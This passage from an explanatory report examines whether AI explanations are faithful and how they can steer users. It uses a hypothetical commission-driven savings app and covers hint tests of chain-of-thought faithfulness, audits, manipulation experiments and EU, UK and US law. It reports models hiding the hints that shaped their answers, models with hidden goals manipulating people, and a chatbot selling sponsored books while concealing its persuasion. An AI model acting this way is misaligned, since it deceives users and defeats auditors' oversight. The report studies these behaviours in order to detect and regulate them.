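A proof does not guarantee that an explanation is complete either. LIME's settings include the number of factors to report, which was five in the main tests by Yadav and colleagues. If the owner of the savings app committed to reporting only two, an explanation could leave out the commission and still come with a valid proof.

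A proof also does not reveal steering. Before committing to anything, the owner could try many methods and settings on past customers and keep the combination that sold the most. The proof would then certify that the owner had applied this manipulative choice consistently.

### The hint test for language models

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular language model wrote a prose explanation, but not that the explanation describes how the model reached its answer. Researchers therefore test explanations by making a known change and checking whether the model mentions it.

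They usually test reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. The researchers ask a question once as it stands and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The score is:

cases where the model switched and mentioned the hint / all cases where the model switched

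The same test would work on the savings app's assistant. A tester could ask it 100 questions about funds, then ask them again after adding a note that the owner earns a commission on Fund A. If the assistant switched to Fund A in 40 cases and mentioned the commission in 10 of them, its score would be 25 percent.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, got the same score in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese developer, scored 39 percent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports these figures and extends the test to 12 models with public weights. Young used 498 multiple-choice questions and the same six types of hint, including the user's own opinion, metadata and unethically obtained information.

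The scores ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its score better than its size did. Scores also varied with the type of hint. On average, the models mentioned hints that appealed to consistency in only 35.5 percent of cases and hints that invited them to agree with the user in 53.9 percent.

These scores depend partly on how the answers are classified, so they are not clear evidence of rapid progress since 2025. Young applied three automated classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall scores differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that invited agreement with the user, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance would predict.

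The customer may also see less than the researchers do. Many reasoning models produce a thinking text, which a provider can hide, and then a visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced one of 12 models. An auditor who could read the thinking text would find the hint mentioned in about 88 percent of these cases, whereas a customer who saw only the answer would find it in about a third. In 55.4 percent of cases, only the thinking text mentioned the hint, and in 11.8 percent neither text did.

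### How much does the hint test show?

Faithful explanations can still get a low score. With four possible answers, a model may switch to the hinted one by chance, and a correct hint may prompt it to find a sound argument that it had missed. *CRoS* (2026) describes a stricter version of the test, which uses open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without help and adds hints that point to a wrong answer. The model is then unlikely to switch to that particular wrong answer by chance.

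A high score is also limited evidence, because it shows only that the model tends to mention the one factor the testers planted, and other factors may have influenced its answer. The test is therefore closer to a spot check for completeness than to a full test of faithfulness. Scores can also depend heavily on the kind of hint. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

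Chen and colleagues found, according to Young, that models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time. This result is the most relevant to the savings app because a model trained only to increase sales is in a similar position. Its training rewards it for using whatever sells, but not for disclosing what it used.

Other researchers cut the chain of thought short or insert mistakes, then check whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the written reasoning probably did not produce it. Young describes an early study of this kind by Lanham and colleagues, who found that the results varied greatly between tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews later work that helps explain why. Chains of thought tend to be faithful when the model needs them to solve the problem, but a model can also keep writing long after it has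 settled on an answer. Choosing between two funds takes little reasoning, so the assistant could easily have settled on its choice before it wrote the explanation.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also examine the numbers it computes as it runs. They often train a probe, a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in those numbers, such as one that appears when the model is about to give a certain answer. A probe can reveal something the written explanation leaves out.

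*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes how language models judge sources. The models responded to whether a source described its methods in convincing language, but they hardly distinguished valid statistics from impossible ones. This bias appeared in the models' internal activity before they wrote any reasoning, and letting them reason at length did not correct it. An assistant with the same weakness might favour a fund because its brochure sounds rigorous, then write an explanation that cites the brochure's figures.

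Finding a pattern in a model's internal activity does not prove that the model used it. The pattern may represent Fund A's commission without affecting the ranking. To test for an effect, researchers can change that activity and see whether the output changes.

They can also try to make a model more open in this way, but it is hard to tell whether they have succeeded. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes attempts to make models mention hints more often by adjusting their internal activity. The overall rate changed substantially in only one model, Gemma-3 12B. Even its explanations may not have become more faithful, because the hint had probably played no part in many of the answers, and the adjustment may just have drawn the model's attention to it. Similarly, if a savings app mentioned commissions in every explanation, users could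 not tell which recommendations the commissions had affected.

### What an outside auditor would need

Auditors need different kinds of evidence to judge whether an explanation is faithful, whether it is complete and whether it steers the reader, so an auditor who can judge one of these may be unable to judge the others.

| Question | What an auditor could do with the savings app | What the auditor would need |
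|---|---|---|
| Is the explanation faithful? | Change the factors it names and see whether the ranking responds as it implies | Freedom to run many invented cases |
| Is it complete? | Change every input in turn and look for influential ones that it leaves out | A list of all inputs, including any instructions hidden from customers |
| Did the owner choose it to steer? | Find out which other texts the owner considered and why it rejected them | Sales tests, training goals and messages to designers |

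For a language model, the auditor should also be able to read the thinking text, because the visible answers reveal much less. With access to the weights, the auditor could search for influences that appear in neither the thinking text nor the answers.

The auditor also has to know that customers get the inspected system, because an owner could present an honest version for inspection and run another one afterwards. A published commitment to a model would prevent this if the owner also had to prove that each recommendation came from that model. Without such proofs, the auditor could occasionally pose as a customer and compare the results.

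An audit's reliability also depends on its test cases. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can pass a cryptographically secure audit and still behave badly in use. It recommends test data that is independent of both the model and its training data, with fresh data for each audit. An auditor who used the same 100 imaginary customers every year would mainly learn how the app treats those 100 customers.

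Evidence that an explanation was chosen to steer users is the hardest to get, because it lies outside the system, in records such as rejected drafts, which the owner has good reason not to keep. If the owner let a model trained to increase sales choose the text, there might be no rejected drafts, and the best evidence would be the model's training goal.

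## Which designs make manipulation harder?

Besides allowing audits, designers can try to build systems in which misleading explanations are less likely to appear or to work. A good safeguard should make people follow bad advice less often without making them reject good advice. Customers of the savings app who became suspicious of everything would avoid the expensive Fund A, but they might also avoid the cheap Fund B.

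### Telling the model to be accurate

A developer can instruct a language model to use only true statements. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this on conspiracy theories in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they felt unsure about, then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The model was allowed to invent evidence in the first two experiments, but in the third it had to persuade people with accurate arguments.

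| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory (out of 100) | Fall in belief when arguing against it (out of 100) | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, instructed to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the instruction, GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them, and its standard safeguards made little difference. The instruction reduced the rise in conspiracy belief by roughly two thirds and left debunking about as effective as before, as a good safeguard should.

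The instruction worked partly because the model failed to promote the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to set out the facts. In the rest, it argued for the theory but had only 64 percent of the standard model's effect. These weaker arguments account for more than half of the reduction, although Costello and colleagues, whose figures show this, attribute it largely to the model's failure to comply.

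The third experiment had a younger sample than the first two, and the researchers treat its results as exploratory because they did not register it separately. But debunking worked about equally well in all three experiments, so the difference in samples probably does not explain the result.

A model can still mislead people while telling the truth. In the third experiment, belief rose by 5.1 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues describe this as paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Fact-checking each sentence separately won't detect it.

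Under the same instruction, the savings app's assistant would have to drop the claim that Fund A has the lowest charges. It could still use the line about seven in ten customers, and cite risk level and past return without mentioning the commission. To prevent this, an instruction would have to cover omissions, for example by requiring the assistant to name whatever put Fund A ahead of Fund B. Costello and colleagues did not test such an instruction.

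The owner also writes the assistant's instructions and can delete this one. A developer could guard against that by training the model to resist instructions to manipulate users. In the fourth experiment, four of the most advanced models at the time had permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21 percent of conversations, usually argued against it, and lowered belief by 14 points.

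A developer who judges models by users' trust has no reason to prefer one that resists being used for manipulation. In the first experiment, trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the model promoted a theory and by 0.37 points after it debunked one. Participants had picked theories they half believed, so the debunking model had to contradict them more. A pooled analysis elsewhere in the paper reports the opposite result, probably by mistake, because the discussion repeats the original finding.

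Corrections can undo some of the damage. After the conversations, a second model received the transcript and the first model's secret instructions, then rebutted the first model's false claims. In the first experiment, this left belief about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came within minutes, and a model that misleads people with true statements leaves few false claims to rebut.

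### Probabilities in place of prose

If fluent reasons persuade people, an interface could omit the reasons and show how likely each answer is to be right. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches using visual puzzles, in which one panel is missing from a grid of nine, and logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test. Twenty people received each form of help, and each person answered ten questions with an AI system that was wrong about four of them. Recovering from an error meant choosing the right answer when the AI gave a wrong one.

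| Shown with the AI's answer | Puzzles: followed the AI when it was right | Puzzles: recovered when it was wrong | LSAT: followed the AI when it was right | LSAT: recovered when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the puzzles, people recovered from 30 of 80 errors with probabilities but from only 13 of 80 with explanations. The original version of the paper reported that recovery differed significantly across the conditions (p < .001), but it gave the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which suggests a copying error. The revised version, renamed *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, has the same percentages but gives a p-value of .055, just above the usual .05 threshold for significance. If the form of help made no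 difference, gaps at least this large would appear in about one in 18 such experiments. The result is suggestive but far less certain than the first version implied.

On the LSAT questions, explanations did better on both measures. People who saw them got 72.5 percent of answers right, compared with 47 percent for those who saw probabilities and 48.5 percent for those who saw only the AI's answer. Readers can check a verbal argument against the text of the question, so a bad argument may reveal the error. But nobody had designed these explanations to deceive, and bad arguments may be harder to spot in text that a company has tuned to sell.

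Earlier research is also mixed. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites one study in which information about uncertainty improved people's decisions and another in which explanations gave no benefit beyond the prediction alone. But in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), most people still adopted a language model's advice when it carried a disclaimer or had its uncertain passages highlighted.

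People also disagree about what a confidence figure means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, and concluded, "So I wouldn't need to do that."

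The same researchers showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong. One, for example, gave a starting dose five times too high. Some participants also saw a label, percentage or sentence that indicated high or low confidence. Indicating high confidence raised an answer's perceived accuracy by 0.15 points on a five-point scale, about as much as being correct did. It had this effect on both right and wrong answers, so a dishonest provider could mislead people with a confidence label as easily as with a dishonest explanation.

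When participants learned that an answer was wrong, they lost more trust if the chatbot had seemed confident. That could discourage false confidence when people can check a chatbot's answers the same day, but the savings app's customers may wait ten years to see how their fund performed.

The app's ranking program produces points, not probabilities. Its owner could present Fund A's 72 points as a "72% match", which looks precise and hides that 20 of the points come from the commission. The chance that Fund A will beat Fund B after charges would be much more useful, but the customer would still depend on the owner to calculate it honestly.

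### Sources and tools for checking

A link to a source lets people check a claim without trusting whoever made it. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants who saw source icons under an answer trusted it slightly more than those who saw a confidence percentage, but no type of indicator changed trust significantly compared with showing none. The icons were part of a screenshot and couldn't be opened, so the experiment measured how reassuring sources look. This matters because people often don't open real sources either.

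In a separate survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI, 947 said they sometimes check chatbots' answers, 14 said they always do and 39 said they never do. The most common ways of checking were looking for more information online and reviewing the sources the chatbot gave. People seldom asked the chatbot how confident it was. These habits are self-reported, and most people have probably checked an answer at least once.

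Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, observed what people do when they can check an answer with one click. They asked 477 people to try a supposed health assistant that gave false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button that checked the answer before they could continue, some could click it if they wished, and the rest had no way to check.

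The warning icon alone did not make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among those who clicked a button (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State University news article). Nearly half of the people with the optional button used it. That is a high rate for such a feature, but more than half accepted or rejected the claim without checking.

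People who chose to check may already have been suspicious, which could explain some of the difference in trust. The group that had to click helps to rule this out. The experiment shows that checking can lower trust in false claims, but not whether it also lowers trust in true ones, because the assistant gave only false information.

Yazan (2026) found that whether people checked an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, not on the answer itself. A voluntary checking tool may therefore miss the most trusting customers, who need it most. People who consulted additional AI sources gave more accurate answers, but those who used an ordinary web search did not. People who ask a second chatbot may differ in other ways, so this does not establish that a second chatbot would help everyone.

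A checking tool in the savings app could link to each fund's official fact sheet. A customer who opened both sheets would see that Fund A does not have the lowest charges. The incomplete text would pass the same check, since Fund A did score well on risk level and past return. A tool that confirms each statement could even make this text more convincing. To catch the problem, the tool would also have to look for important facts that the explanation omits.

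### A cooler, less personal assistant

Some people would also restrict how friendly or personal an assistant can be. Liao and Sundar found that a more conversational assistant made false health claims seem more credible, and Yazan found that a chatbot's warmth indirectly made people agree more with its wrong answers. However, in *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) found that a neutral assistant with no personal touches persuaded people the most.

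Researchers asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to decide on a budget for an imaginary city that faced flooding. Participants first read experts' advice to set money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. It made the same arguments to everyone, but for some participants it added warmth, with praise and emojis, for some it added analogies from their own job, studies or hobbies, and for some it added both.

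An assistant that either was warm or used personal analogies, but not both, reduced confidence in the experts by about 7 points less, on a scale of 0 to 100, than a neutral assistant did. With both, the reduction was also slightly smaller than with the neutral assistant, but that difference could be due to chance. The assistant's manner had no detectable effect on people's decisions. In every version, 54 to 60 percent of those who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it. Neither warmth nor personal analogies significantly affected trust in the assistant.

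These results do not show that warmth makes an assistant safer. The personal version announced that it would base its explanations on the participant's background, and the warm version opened with stock praise. Yazan and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised this as an attempt to persuade them. They might not notice the attempt if the assistant were more skilful. When the researchers accounted for the length and readability of the answers, neither warmth nor personal analogies had a significant effect alone.

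The experiment also tested only one kind of personalisation, in which the assistant presented the same arguments with different analogies. Li and Yin's system instead chose explanations by predicting how people would react to them. Even if a ban on emojis is not worthwhile, a limit on using customers' data to select reasons could still be.

Changing the tone of the Fund A explanation would do little to prevent manipulation. "Fund A scored well on your risk level and its five-year return" is already neutral, and a customer might trust it more for that reason. The owner also can't assume that customers who know about AI will protect themselves, because participants who rated their own knowledge of AI higher were more likely to follow the assistant.

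### Testing before release

Developers can check for manipulation by testing a system on people before releasing it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that Google DeepMind used on its Gemini 3 Pro model. The protocol involved 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and covered public policy, health and investment.

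The investment task resembles the savings app. Participants divided an imaginary sum, such as 1,000 pounds, between a stable fund and a risky one. They then discussed the choice with the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one fund, and divided the money again. Finally, they could keep a small bonus or stake it on their strategy. One version of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another had only the hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone. A third group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of using the model.

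The protocol measures how often the model tries to manipulate people separately from how often it succeeds. An automated classifier measures attempts by checking for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. The protocol measures success by whether people change their minds or act in line with the model's goal.

The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the public policy task. There, 30.3 percent of replies contained at least one when the model had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8 percent when it had only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views or got them to act. In the investment task, the version told to manipulate more often strengthened views people already held. It was no better than the other version at getting people to switch sides or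 stake their bonus, but both did better than the cards.

Some tactics may even backfire. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief, while attacks on other groups were associated with larger ones. Similarly, in an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, giving an agent with a hidden goal a list of psychological tactics did not make it more successful. A developer who only counted tactics could therefore approve a model that steers people just as effectively without them.

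Measuring success has a different weakness, because it also counts people whom the model persuaded with good arguments. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that participants in the investment task may simply have engaged more deeply with the details in conversation than with cards. The cards were biased too, so the experiment does not show what people would have chosen after reading balanced information.

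Results from one setting may not apply to another. The model was most effective in the investment task and least effective in the health task. Participants in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tests its app on British customers would therefore learn little about how it affects Indian customers.

The classifier might count the app's line "seven in ten customers like you chose it" as pressure to conform, but the text that only leaves out the commission contains none of the eight tactics. A test of success could catch both texts by comparing people who read them with people who read a balanced summary of the two funds. The test would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent in the share choosing Fund A.

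Someone would also have to test the finished app, because the language model's developer cannot know whether the app's owner will later instruct the model to favour funds that pay commission.

The owner's sales tests already resembled this kind of test. The owner used the results to choose a text, though they could also have shown which texts to reject. Testing protects customers only if whoever sets the standard does not want the app to fail it.

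### Separating the explainer from the seller

All these measures are weaker when the company that controls the explanation also profits from the sale. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot keeps recommending sponsored products but stops trying to sell them. The researchers asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue. They had randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

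| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

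The detection score is the average share of the books a person suspected that really were sponsored, with zero for anyone who suspected nothing.

When the chatbot used the books' original descriptions instead of its own sales pitch, the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61 to 27 percent. Keeping the sales pitch but adding labels that disclosed someone had paid lowered the share by only about 6 points, which could be due to chance. These labels didn't explain how the chatbot was trying to influence the reader. Live labels that named each tactic and its purpose had a much larger effect in the experiment by Smith and colleagues, but that experiment was about beliefs, not purchases.

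GPT-5.2, which had mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, did not differ significantly from the other four models in how well it sold books in the book experiment. A model may be able to recognise a conspiracy theory as false and harmful, but "you would enjoy this book" contains nothing obvious to refuse. Training a model not to promote gross falsehoods may therefore fail to protect people from ordinary salesmanship, including the kind used to sell Fund A.

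Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse on average than the other books. But the savings app favours funds that pay commission, and these are often more expensive. Neutral descriptions would not change the ranking, so Fund A would still come first.

The owner could go further and have a separate program write the explanations, without access to commissions or sales figures. This program would have no incentive to favour Fund A, but it also could not explain why Fund A came first. It would probably cite risk level and past return, so the text would still be incomplete. The program therefore needs access to the commission data but must not be rewarded for the commissions.

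An outside service that customers pay for would meet that condition if it had access to the ranking program, but not if it accepted referral fees from fund companies. Without access, the service could not explain the app's ranking, but it could still help the customer choose by comparing the two funds.

Users can take some control of the explanation. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short added request from the user removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve models tested, but this remedy did not apply to harmful sponsored products. Similarly, a plain table was the least persuasive format in the route-planning experiment by Masters and colleagues.

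A customer who asked the savings app for a table of risk level, five-year return and charges would see that Fund A has the same risk level as Fund B, but a lower return and higher charges. But the customer would have to know which columns to request, and the owner's assistant would fill them in.

Few owners would offer such a table unless customers left for an app that did or the law required it. If the results for books carried over to funds, replacing the sales pitch with neutral descriptions would reduce the share of customers who buy a fund that pays commission from 61% to 27%, and the owner would earn less commission.

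## What do laws and company rules require?

In the European Union, consumer and financial law forbid the owner of the savings app from selling Fund A with a misleading explanation. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, protects the customer less than its ban on manipulation suggests. No EU or American rule discussed here gives customers a right to an independent inspection of the explanation, so enforcement usually depends on someone first discovering the sales commission.

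### The ban on manipulative AI

*Article 5* of the AI Act bans some uses of AI altogether, and the first item on its list concerns manipulation. Nobody may sell or use an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
- It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently than they otherwise would.
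- The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July regulation that amended the Act, postponed other duties but did not change this date. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). National authorities can fine companies up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

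The false text about Fund A's charges is a deceptive technique if the owner knows it is false. The line about seven in ten customers is harder to classify, because it is true but the owner chose it for its effect on sales. Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban requires intention. According to Privacy World (2025), the Commission's guidelines require an intention to cause significant harm, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate.

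The Forum's reading fits the law better. Article 5 covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, and under Recital 29, part of the Act's preamble, no one has to have intended the harm. A model that learned to steer customers because its training rewarded sales could therefore fall under the ban, although its owner could cite the word "purposefully" to argue otherwise.

The distortion must also go beyond what the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) call "lawful persuasion". Privacy World summarises this as persuasion that is transparent and respects people's autonomy. A company that discloses its commission and then argues for Fund A would normally qualify. The steering text is less transparent because the customer cannot tell why the owner picked it.

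The owner could still rely on Recital 29, which spares common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, if they comply with other laws. Shops have long told customers that a product is popular, so the outcome may depend on whether the text breaks consumer law. The guidelines do not settle this, since they are not binding and authorities must assess each case separately, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Prohibited practices*.

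An authority would also need evidence that the text changed people's decisions. Suppose 100,000 customers see the steering text and 60,000 of them buy Fund A, while a controlled test suggests that 50,000 would have bought it after reading a balanced summary. If each buyer invests 10,000 euros, the text led 10,000 people to lose about 1,900 euros each, or 19 million euros in total. But the chance that the text made the difference for any one buyer is only one in six. Article 5 mentions groups as well as individuals, so an authority could rely on the total if someone had run the test.

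The last condition, significant harm, may be the hardest to meet. Losing 1,900 euros could be serious for some customers, but someone who invests 500 euros would lose only about 95. In its guidelines, the Commission tells authorities to consider how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. It is still uncertain whether many losses of 95 euros would add up to significant harm.

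The Act also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI systems. Its transparency duties generally apply from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe. Disclosure would not help the customer much, since the AI label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment did not make the chatbot less persuasive.

### The right to an explanation

If an automated decision seriously affects someone, Article 86 of the AI Act lets them ask afterwards for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. This right covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including judging whether people can get credit.

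Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the exceptions in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* do not include it. But the rules that define high-risk uses such as credit scoring apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, a company could argue that it has no high-risk systems to explain.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already provides a similar right. When a decision with legal or similarly serious effects is fully automated, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in case C-203/22.

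The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator, relying on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month. But her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, it answered only in part, citing trade secrets.

On 27 February 2025 the CJEU ruled that an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company has to explain its procedure and principles but need not disclose its algorithm. A complicated formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that a company might instead describe how different personal data would have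 changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

Datenschutz notizen reports that Austrian law had generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would endanger a trade secret. The court rejected this blanket exception. A company that claims a trade secret must now give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

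### Must the explanation be true?

The European rules emphasize whether people can understand an explanation more than whether it is faithful. Article 86 requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful", a standard that a plausible but inaccurate explanation could meet. A court would probably reject a deliberate lie, but the article sets no test of accuracy.

The ruling in C-203/22 goes further. Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* describes the dispute as one over the procedure and principles "actually applied", a phrase the court also used. An invented reason cannot meet that standard. For instance, the bank that refused Amira would break the rule if it cited a 45,000-euro threshold that it did not apply to everyone.

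The court did not tell companies how to choose among true explanations, so a bank with many valid counterfactuals could pick the one least likely to prompt a complaint. It is also unclear how someone would discover that an explanation was false. The Austrian customer had a clue, having been refused despite a good score, but most rejected applicants have no such contradiction to point to. The case summary in the Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), written by an adviser to the court, includes checking whether the information is accurate and consistent with the rating in its list of issues.

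American lending law more clearly requires explanations to be faithful, and this requirement is much older than today's AI systems. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific principal reasons. According to the official commentary, these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

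| Rule | Who can use it | Must the explanation be faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86, AI Act | People seriously affected by decisions based on most listed high-risk systems | The text does not specify |
| Article 15(1)(h), GDPR | People subject to serious, fully automated decisions | Yes, after C-203/22, but the company can select among true explanations |
| Regulation B, United States | Applicants refused credit | Yes, and it must include every principal reason |

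These rights probably don't cover the savings app. The AI Act does not list investment recommendations as a high-risk use, and the GDPR right is unlikely to apply because the customer makes the final decision. A customer steered into a 10,000-euro investment therefore probably cannot demand an explanation under these rules, although someone refused a 10-euro phone contract can.

### Consumer and financial law

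The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers the fund example much better. Under Article 6, a sales practice can be misleading even if every statement in it is correct, as long as the overall presentation is likely to deceive an average consumer about certain matters, including the trader's motives, and to affect their decision. Article 7 also forbids traders to omit information that consumers need for an informed decision.

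The incomplete text and the steering text could both be challenged under these articles, because both suggest that Fund A won on merit. An authority would not have to prove that the owner intended this impression or that any customer lost money. Courts and authorities can also demand evidence for a trader's factual claims and treat a claim as inaccurate if the trader provides none.

The directive also bans search results that fail to disclose payments for a higher ranking. When lawmakers added this rule in 2019, they noted that such a payment can be a higher commission on each sale. That closely describes Fund A's 20 points, although the owner might argue that an assistant's recommendation is not a search result.

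Because the app recommends investments, it probably also has to comply with MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. Firms must give clients information that is "fair, clear and not misleading", and must disclose costs and any commission. A firm that describes its advice as independent cannot keep commissions. Advisers must also consider whether an equivalent product would suit the client, taking cost into account, and this assessment should have identified Fund B.

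The customer also receives a written statement of how the recommended investment suits them. The owner could write most of it from the incomplete text, which cites the customer's risk level and Fund A's past return. The statement has to explain why Fund A is suitable, but another suitable fund can still be better. The commission will appear in the documents, possibly several pages from the explanation that persuades the customer to buy.

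EU rules on dark patterns are spread across several laws. The Digital Services Act forbids manipulative interfaces but applies only to online platforms, and it excludes practices that the consumer directive or the GDPR already covers. A separate rule for financial contracts made remotely has applied since June 2026.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the consumer directive. The proposal keeps the existing rules on misleading actions and omissions and adds new ones for digital markets. Article 10 would forbid any trader to run an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" (quoted in EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The ban would replace the rule on financial contracts and would no longer depend on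 whether the trader runs a platform.

The proposal also covers AI systems that conclude contracts for consumers. Under Article 26(4)(b), such a system would have to disclose any conflict of interest and any payment its provider received for proposing a contract, then ask the consumer to confirm. This would apply even if the consumer had told the system to buy without asking. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at William Fry, compares this to an agent's duty of loyalty. An AI agent funded by commissions would have to ask the consumer each time, while one funded by subscriptions could act alone.

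This rule is close to what the savings app's customer needs, but financial services fall outside Article 26. The new rule would require an assistant to disclose a commission for buying books, but not one for buying Fund A. The exclusion may exist because financial rules already cover commissions, but those rules do not require the app to stop and disclose the conflict at the moment it recommends Fund A.

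Disclosure may also do less than lawmakers hope. In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels did little to reduce sales of sponsored books. Asking people to confirm might help more, or they might click through the request as they do with cookie notices.

The proposal is not yet law because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on it. The rules would apply 12 months after entry into force. According to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026), the Commission could then fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome parts of the proposal but leave open whether it would protect people who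 use AI agents.

### Britain and the United States

British regulators have issued guidance applying existing consumer law to AI agents. Under the guidance, as summarised in Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, businesses should train and test an agent so that it does not mislead customers through what it says or omits, and should monitor its performance after release. The law firm Cripps lists the related concern that highly personalised agents may steer people in ways they do not fully understand. The guidance creates no new right to inspect an agent, but under it a company cannot excuse a selective explanation by saying that software wrote it.

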